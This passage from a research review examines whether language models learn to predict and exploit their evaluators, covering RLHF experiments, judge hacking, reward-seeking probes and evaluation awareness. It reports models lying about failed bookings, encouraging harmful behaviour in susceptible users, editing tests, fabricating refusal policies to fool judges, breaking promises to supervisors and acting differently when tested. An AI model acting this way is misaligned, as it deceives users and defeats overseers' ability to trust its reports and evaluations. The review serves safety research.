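| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they don't seem to have become careless. But the trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators struggled to follow them and relied on running tests. One program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set.

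As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect reward, which the model earned only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. People judged the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than in the original training. Both kinds of run used reinforcement learning, so the control rules out the explanation that such training makes any model more convincing, and suggests that the mistakes in the reward were the cause.

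The control is cleaner for programs than for passages. For passages, the perfect reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so training did not reward good arguments, and people often marked themselves as unsure. The model's low approval may be partly due to weak arguments.

Neither version had to know anything about its evaluators. A program that handles small, ordinary inputs will pass simple tests whoever writes them, and the reward alone could teach a model to write such programs. Wen and colleagues, however, suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people would write. Researchers could check this by stating in the prompt that the reviewer always tries very large numbers. A model that was predicting its reviewer would then handle large numbers correctly and make its mistakes elsewhere, while one that had only learned a habit of writing programs for small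 inputs would keep making the same mistakes.

### The missing passages

The passage experiment had a serious flaw. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and its reward could depend only on how convincing it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

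They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they removed the missing text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline depended on more than the missing text. They ran these tests only on the Chatbot Arena version.

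Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information intentionally, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is true of many evaluators, and Lang and colleagues' theory of partial observation covers this situation. But developers would normally make sure the model itself could read the text it was answering questions about. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

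The result on reading passages remains useful evidence about transfer, because the critics did not rerun the human study. The model learned its arguments from a reward model with no access to the passage, but they also worked on people who had the passage in front of them, at least when those people had only three minutes. The criticism weakens the programming result less, but that experiment also had flaws. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model.

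### Learning which users to exploit

Users reveal more about themselves to a model than evaluators do. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to treat users differently if they were susceptible to manipulation.

Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. In most settings, another copy of the same model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth, and repeated the process over several rounds.

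In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and the users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, the model played a therapist and learned to give users permission to drink, gamble or steal when they wanted it.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward bad advice. The model received notes on each user's character that described that 2% as gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the susceptible users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

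This is the closest any of these experiments come to modeling individual people, but the model could read whom to exploit almost directly from the notes. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other ways of distinguishing the two groups, keeping the groups equal in size.

| What distinguished susceptible users | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Notes showing that they liked red, where the others liked blue | To target them, faster than with notes about gullibility |
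| Subtle differences in their messages, with no notes | To target them in conversations with two replies, but with difficulty in conversations with one |
| Nothing until after the model's first reply | To act harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% with the others |

A preference for red doesn't indicate how good a person's judgment is, so a learned cue is enough to explain the first result. The model might have used the notes about gullibility in the same way, as a label that correlated with high ratings. The last result is harder to explain this way because the model had to pick up the difference from how the user responded, though the signal might still have been simple, such as whether the user sounded pleased.

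The model was also fairly inaccurate without notes. If only 2% of users had been susceptible, and the model had behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of conversations with other users, about 7% of the harmful conversations would have involved a susceptible user. Targeting such a small group successfully probably depended on the notes.

A follow-up could test whether the model learned the color cue or learned to recognize susceptible people. After training on colors, researchers could introduce users who like blue but whose messages show that they accept whatever the therapist tells them. The model would advise these users well if it had learned the cue, but would start to exploit them if it had learned to recognize susceptibility.

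Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to plan its replies in a private scratchpad, which it had not used in training. In one case, it wrote that the user depended on it for guidance and that it needed to validate his beliefs so he would keep coming back. This is another hint that it was modeling the user. But it also wrote justifications for almost anything that training had rewarded, and the researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect what caused the reply.

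Some of the dishonesty carried over to new settings. A model trained to advise people about risky choices also lied consistently about failed bookings, though it hadn't trained on booking tasks. Its training involved no opponent, so competition may not be what made the Werewolves model more evasive as an assistant.

The problem was also hard to catch. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking model stopped claiming success and instead talked users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly showed no change after training, and they showed no change at all for the model that targeted only 2% of users.

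The experiments used only simulated users, who were sometimes implausible. They show that training can produce targeting if some users would reward a therapist for encouraging them to gamble, but not how many people would do so.

### Feedback from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to earn "love" reactions from real users, who usually left them at the end of a conversation. The models began to say "bye!" more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The most heavily trained version said goodbye even when the user had typed gibberish. It had evidently learned that farewells go with good ratings without learning why users give them, since knowing their reasons would have given it no cause to say goodbye in response to gibberish.

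The best-known case in a deployed system came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI describes the incident in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update reached all users on April 25. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

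The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company did not report a comparison in which only the ratings reward was added, so its exact contribution is unknown.

User approval also affected the decision to release the model. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good, though none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, which were the same kind of approval that had helped to cause the problem.

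A general habit of agreeing with people would be enough to produce GPT‑4o's sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had a single default personality, and 500 million people used it each week. The model may have tailored its flattery to individual users somewhat, because its memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI found no evidence that memory did so broadly.

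To test whether a model tailors its feedback, researchers could have two users present the same weak business plan, one who has previously thanked the model for praise and one who has thanked it for criticism. A model with a general habit of praising users would praise the plan both times. If it criticized the plan only for the second user, that would suggest it was predicting what each user would approve of, although the second user would get more honest feedback as a result.

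### When the evaluator is another model

Experiments with model judges are much cheaper than experiments with people, and in 2026 several researchers used them to study exploitation in more detail. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then favored the answers the model had accepted. Zhou calls this self-play, although the model had no opponent.

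The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Over training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, training did not inflate the judge's acceptance rate.

Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate then exceeds the true accuracy by

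(1 − *a*)*f* − *am*,

which can never be more than 1 − *a*. A model that is right 20% of the time can therefore look up to 80 percentage points better than it is. When Zhou let the model write out its reasoning, it was right about 84% of the time, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and it was about 9 after training. The danger is greatest on tasks that the model usually gets wrong.

The same problem appeared without any training when Zhou generated several answers to programming and competition mathematics problems and kept those the judge liked best. A model learns nothing about its judge from this selection. It only needs to produce some wrong answers that look right, and selection will favor them. Training makes such answers more common, but this result shows that a model can exploit a judge without predicting it.

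Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, asked what determines how quickly and how badly a judge is fooled. Two possibilities are the capability gap between the judge and the model it is judging, and the quality of the judge alone. Wang trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the same kind of math problems, using fixed judges of different sizes. The table shows how far each Qwen judge's rate of accepting wrong answers moved from its starting point toward 100%.

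| Judge | Training the 0.5-billion model | Training the 1.5-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 98% | 97% |
| 3 billion parameters | 82% | 65% |
| 7 billion parameters | 37% | 41% |

Larger judges resisted better within each model family, but size was a poor guide across families. When the smaller model was trained, the figure was 67% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 85% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge. Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less in the end.

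The capability gap between judge and model was a weaker predictor of how soon the judge was fooled. The 3-billion judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5-billion model than the 7-billion judge had over the 1.5-billion model, yet the 3-billion judge was fooled about 3.5 times sooner. Twelve combinations are too few to settle the matter, and Wang included only one judge smaller than the model in training. The larger model also did not consistently fool a given judge faster than the smaller one did. If these models succeeded by modeling the judge, the more capable one should have had an advantage. The lack of a consistent advantage fits the idea of a learned habit, but both models are tiny by 2026 standards, and a frontier model might behave differently.

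Wang also ran a control that rewarded correct answers. It raised the larger model's accuracy on new problems by 5.4 percentage points, while no combination with a judge raised it by more than 4. The smaller model did not clearly improve even in the control, so the judge may not be the cause of its flat accuracy.

### Mistakes that fool other judges

A trick that works on one judge may work on others. Zhou had different models judge the wrong answers from before and after the first round of training.

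| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

Transfer was strong for Gemma and the larger Qwen model but weaker for Llama. Even a panel that had to agree unanimously accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The judges all seem prone to accepting answers that look plausible, so misleading them didn't require identifying the particular judge.

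In Wang's experiments, transfer depended on the judge used in training. Wrong answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, but some of those that had fooled the stronger Qwen judges did. The prover-verifier games suggest a similar pattern, in which a better checker may leave subtler mistakes. In one answer that fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge, the model correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41, a mistake that a person in a hurry could easily miss too.

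Judges can protect themselves from plausible mistakes by solving the problem first. When Zhou only told the judge to recompute the answer, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted about 1%. Human evaluators could try the same on questions they can answer, but much of the concern about oversight involves questions they can't.

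Other tricks transfer between models but would probably fail with people. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on general requests using a small Qwen judge, which had learned to imitate the reasoning and scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Both the Qwen judge and gpt-oss-120b gave the trained model excellent scores. When asked for an essay about habits for success, the trained model refused, invented a platform policy against writing essays, marked the end of its response, and added a note praising the refusal.

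The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, though GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training. The model scored 89.6% in creative writing, above the 85.2% of Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5. But a user who wanted an essay would immediately notice that there wasn't one, so people probably don't share this weakness with models.

The model used the same fake policy routine in all of the more than 100 outputs that the researchers inspected, whatever the request. Its scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 updates, then much faster. This suggests that the model found the routine by trial and error, although the fake policy looks like the work of a model that understands how judges read. Researchers could test this by stating in the prompt whether a person or a model will grade the answer. If the model wrote the essay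 for the person and kept the fake policy for the model judge, it would be distinguishing between evaluators.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues had the judge compare pairs of the model's own answers, so that each answer earned reward by beating the others. The model again learned to praise itself, and it also inserted made-up requirements that its own answer met into the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine and mark down the competing answer for ignoring them. On the benchmark's harder prompts, this model scored 86.2%, compared with 39.1% for the model from the first experiment. The second judge was also larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from making the answers compete.

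## Reasoning about graders and tests in frontier models

In most of the approval experiments, a simple habit could explain a model's success with its judge. But frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, sometimes write out what they think a scoring process rewards before they answer. This may show that a model recognizes that a task is a test and not real work, that it is predicting what the grader rewards, or that it is modeling what a particular evaluator or user knows, believes or tends to miss. A model could do each of these without the next, just as a student can know she is sitting an exam without knowing what earns marks, or know the marking scheme without knowing anything about the teacher who will apply it. Transfer from games would matter most for modeling people, but most observations of frontier models concern tests and automated graders.

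### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A model that does whatever its grader rewards behaves just like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished between the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that this changes its behavior.

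The researchers used training to change the model's beliefs. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may suspect a trick. When a prompt contrasted a grader's preference with users' preference, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote its code the way the users preferred.

1. They chose a harmless coding habit with two options, such as putting text in single or double quotation marks.
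2. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, memos and news articles, which implied that OpenAI's automated grader prefers single quotes. It wrote as many again implying that users prefer double quotes.
3. One copy of the model under study trained on all these documents, as in pretraining. A second copy trained on a set with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks that mentioned neither preference.

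The result is the difference

*R*₁ − *R*₂,

where *R*₁ is how often the first copy uses single quotes and *R*₂ is how often the second does. If it is positive, the model sides with the grader over the users. A rate that is already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further, so the researchers usually compare log-odds, log(*R*/(1 − *R*)). On that scale, a rise from 50% to 90% counts the same as a rise from 90% to 98.8%.

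The documents have to describe two parties who disagree. In early trials where they described only one party, models assumed everybody else would agree with that party. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The documents also never describe an AI system following anyone's preference, since a model could simply imitate that.

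To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users. The original model already favored the grader, and the training had apparently not fully overcome this. Changes in score between versions of one model are therefore more informative than any single score.

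### Sensitivity to the grader during training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model, all from reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when the grader disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Results changed little across checkpoints when the disagreement didn't involve the grader. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on the short programming tasks but uncertain on some others, including a set of realistic exercises.

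They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, an agent needed a restricted tool to finish its work but had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. It had broken the promise about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they made it dishonest. Only the belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior much. In a second task, where the model could falsify safety reports, which of the two beliefs it held also made a much larger difference for the late checkpoint than for the early one.

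The same researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming problems. Redwood rewarded any solution that passed a set of tests, and both models learned to edit the tests. The figures below show how much more often a model used a coding style when it believed the grader, rather than the opposing party, preferred that style.

| Model | Before Redwood's training | After |
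|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Kimi K2.5's figures may be smaller partly because it is a Chinese model and the documents were all about OpenAI. Redwood's training involved no opponent, so a model can become much more sensitive to its grader without competition. This result is probably the most useful one in the paper for the question of transfer, because the training method is known and the trained model is compared with the same model before that training. It doesn't show whether competition would have had a smaller or larger effect.

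The method measures a model's tendency to act on a grader's preferences more than its skill at inferring them, because the documents state what the grader prefers. In hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 was much better at using an opponent's beliefs than at inferring them. The method also can't show whether a model would adjust to an individual reviewer, because it tests sensitivity to an automated grader and the "users" in the documents are a worldwide community of programmers.

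The evidence about training stages comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend, although that can't easily explain why the late checkpoint responded so differently from the early one.

### Grader reasoning in training checkpoints

The o3 checkpoints also wrote about their graders without being trained on any such documents. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the same stage of o3's training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, which includes both recognizing a test and predicting a grader. In a tabletop game, a player metagames by acting on something their character couldn't know.

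Metagaming became more common over this stage in both alignment and capability tests. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though it hadn't trained on tasks of this kind. In capability tests that share stayed at zero, so the model was reasoning more about scoring there without showing any sign that it suspected an alignment test.

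Much of this reasoning was about how a program might score the answer. In one task, the model guessed that another language model would judge whether its response was believable, then that the scoring might check for certain keywords. It called its situation both an "evaluation" and a "training environment", so it was trying to predict the grader without having settled which of these it was in. Schoen and Nitishinskaya count reasoning as metagaming whether or not it is correct, so a higher rate of metagaming doesn't mean better predictions.

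They also found signs that the model's tendency to reason about being evaluated had changed more than its skill at recognizing tests. Its ability to tell records of real use from records of tests did not improve significantly over this period. In another test, reasoning about being evaluated became more common during training when the prompt said that a high score would block the model's deployment, but not when it said that a low score would. A model that had simply become better at spotting tests should have mentioned them more often in both versions.

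Safety training had mixed effects, as the rates of metagaming in three tests show.

| Test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A programming task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Pressure to falsify logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the last test, the rate of misbehavior also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for its own sake or stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. The released o3 also scored lower than two training checkpoints in the forum post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, and readers of the post suggested that safety training was the reason.

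The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* goes through the published examples from the transcripts and questions whether they show metagaming. Their wording is often hard to interpret. During training, for instance, "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly came to refer to oversight outside the task, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a separate sample.

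Anthropic has found similar reasoning in its own models, according to evidence reviewed in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their answers to it. A monitor of the network's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

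The review's evidence for Claude Fable 5, taken from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, goes further. Linear probes showed that the model internally distinguished tasks with easily exploited graders from tasks with more robust ones, and the distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The representation therefore contributed to the model's score, which a probe alone can't establish. These results are good evidence that a frontier model can learn to predict graders, but the graders were those used in training and weren't necessarily human.

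One case from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview comes a little closer to modeling a person. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and considered how a perfect score would look to anyone who checked. That requires some idea of what a reviewer would find suspicious. But the reviewer was hypothetical, and the model had no information about any individual, so general knowledge about people would have been enough.

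### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it may be undergoing a test. Published rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, counted how often a model considered that it might be in an alignment test (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's measure for Claude Mythos 5.2 is stricter. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator examines the model's internal activity during a simulated conversation, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. Apollo Research's figures for two OpenAI models, reported by the news site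 Forkast, cover only what the models wrote.

| Model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, a checkpoint | Writing that it may be in an alignment test | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Writing that it may be in an alignment test | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal recognition of a test that affects a choice | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal recognition of a test that affects a choice | 43% |
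| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Considering that it may be in an alignment test | 96% |

The last two rows describe nearly the same model, but the tests were different, and considering a possibility is a much weaker condition than acting on it. Evaluation awareness has mostly increased in recent models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports more signs that the model knew it was being tested. The lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is an exception, though a model that writes about tests less often may still recognize them.

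None of these rates show whether the model knew what the test was for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined this directly, in a study of how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to how well it did. A correct description of what the evaluation measured made it do much better, and an incorrect one made it do much worse.

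For these agents, predicting the grader mattered much more than recognizing the test, but they were not especially good at predicting the grader. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real use, and the gap was widest for the models that most often stated the wrong objective. A model that tries to please a grader can do worse than one that just does the task.

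A small outside experiment may contradict this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. But the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so Fable 5.2 may have been responding to that hint rather than to being tested. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

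Models can also be wrong about what is simulated. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model that mistakes real people for simulations has failed to recognize that there is a person to model, so high evaluation awareness is poor evidence of insight into people.

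### What developers disclose about training

Competitive training might have contributed to any of these behaviors, but outsiders can't tell, because developers seldom disclose how much of it a model has had. The main text of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes o3's training as focused on capabilities and doesn't mention training with or against other agents. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't report how much of the training was competitive either. They found metagaming in games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they used that game to test the model, not to train it.

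Anthropic's documents also don't explain what changed in training between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, which showed more evaluation awareness. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a separate section on how often the model writes about its graders, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful difference between the card's summary of the model's training and the summaries for earlier models.

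Current proposals for greater openness wouldn't fill this gap. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers report five things about their models' written reasoning, including how faithful it is and whether outsiders can read it. These disclosures would help people judge whether they can trust the reasoning, but none concerns the opponents a model trained against.

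Even if a developer disclosed that a tenth of a model's reinforcement learning was self-play, it would still be unclear whether self-play caused the model to reason about graders. Almost all reinforcement learning uses a grader, so the rest of the training could also have taught the model to predict graders. The model also becomes more capable and sees more tasks that look like tests as training continues, and either change could contribute. Isolating the effect of competition would require training two matched copies of the model, one with an opponent and one without.

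Researchers could then apply contrastive belief updates to both copies. If the competitive copy responded more strongly to beliefs about its grader, competition would have increased its sensitivity to those beliefs. To study how the model reasons about a particular person, they could replace the grader with two named reviewers who prefer different coding styles, and tell the model which of them will read its work. Giving the model documents about the reviewers would test only whether it uses what it knows about each. If it instead saw a few of each reviewer's past verdicts, it would have to infer their preferences, which is closer to what a player does in Werewolves.

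## Separating what pretraining supplies from what competition adds

A model probably learns a great deal about people in pretraining, and two matched copies would both start with that knowledge. A model that predicts its evaluators well after playing Werewolves may have been able to do so before its first game.

### Why predicting text rewards predicting people

In pretraining, a model receives a penalty of −log *p* for each word, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a story says that Anna put her keys in a drawer and went out, and Ben moved them to a shelf. Anna comes home and looks for her keys in the "drawer". A model that gave this word a probability of 95% receives a penalty of 0.05, while one that went by the keys' actual location and gave it only 5% receives a penalty of 3.0. Pretraining therefore rewards keeping track of what Anna knows,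 even though nobody has labeled the story as a test of this.

The same applies to writers and their readers. Somebody writing to a landlord leaves out what the landlord already knows, and a forum reply often depends on how its author misread the question. A model that infers these things will predict the words better. But simpler patterns also help. People in stories usually look for things where they left them, so a model could learn to predict this without tracking anybody's beliefs.

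According to *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, if the statistics of language fully accounted for people's answers in a false-belief task, theory of mind could in principle come from exposure to language alone. Trott, Taylor and colleagues gave such a task to 41 open-weight models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. Larger models were more sensitive to what a character could know, but language statistics didn't fully explain the human results, according to the summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). Frontier models are far larger than most models in the game experiments, so they probably start with more of this skill and may have less to learn from games.

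### Tests of theory of mind

The best-known evidence that models learned some theory of mind from text comes from Michal Kosinski's 2024 study. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks so that models couldn't have memorized them. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025).

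Tomer Ullman then showed that small changes could make a model fail. In one original task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label. In Ullman's version the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 didn't recognize that this changed what the person believed. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks.

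In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) also tried alterations of this kind on people. GPT models did badly, but the 757 human participants also failed on half of the alterations. Failing an altered task is therefore weak evidence that a model has no theory of mind.

In the main tests, GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding false beliefs, hints and irony, but it did poorly on stories about social blunders. In one, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not realizing that Jill has just bought them. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that it couldn't tell from the story. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly, as it did for every story. It could make the inference but wouldn't commit to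 it, perhaps because of training meant to make it cautious. Later training can apparently hide a skill learned in pretraining, so other training might reveal such a skill without improving it.

Models from 2025 also failed some altered theory of mind tasks. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini on new alterations. In one story, somebody moves a flower onto a suitcase, where a returning character would see it at once. None of the models solved this kind of alteration. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and predicted that the character would look in the old place. That answer suggests a memorized plot, though de Haan and colleagues think the models had trouble picturing the scene.

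The gap between answering questions about beliefs and acting on them in *EnactToM*'s hard tasks partly reflects how the researchers built the tasks. A program wrote the tasks using examples that current models had mostly failed, and it relied more heavily on failed examples for the hard set. On the standard set, Gemini-Pro completed the task in 39% of attempts but passed the belief questions in only 28%, so neither measure is a reliable substitute for the other.

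### What probes can show

Researchers have also looked for theory of mind in models' activations. In 2024, Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang used linear probes to decode what characters in short stories believed. Shifting the activations along the directions the probes had found changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs. The same year, Yida Chen and colleagues probed a Llama-2 chat model for information about the person it was talking to. They could estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and they built a dashboard, TalkTuner, that showed users these estimates and let them change them. Llama-2 had learned from text and human feedback, so a model can represent its user without competitive training.

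A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information that the probe can decode, but not that the model uses it. Sobotka and colleagues found models that failed to act on beliefs a probe could decode. The probe may also have picked up something that accompanies a belief, such as a sentence saying that a character left the room. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it in the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes too, as Zhu and colleagues did.

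A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, because the model may store it in a more complicated form. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* argues, as its title indicates, that models don't keep beliefs and facts in separate places. If so, a probe for a separate store of beliefs might find nothing. Similarly, a probe fitted before training may stop working afterward only because training moved the information, so each version of the model needs its own probe.

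### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by letting models attempt each problem many times. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

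1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 independent attempts, so many attempts can reveal an ability that the model rarely shows.

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found correct reasoning for 24. Reinforcement learning had made good solutions more frequent but had reduced variety somewhat. *What Broke & Why* reports the same pattern in a small test on Qwen3-14B, where training raised first-attempt accuracy by 2.1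 points but the base model solved more problems with 64 attempts.

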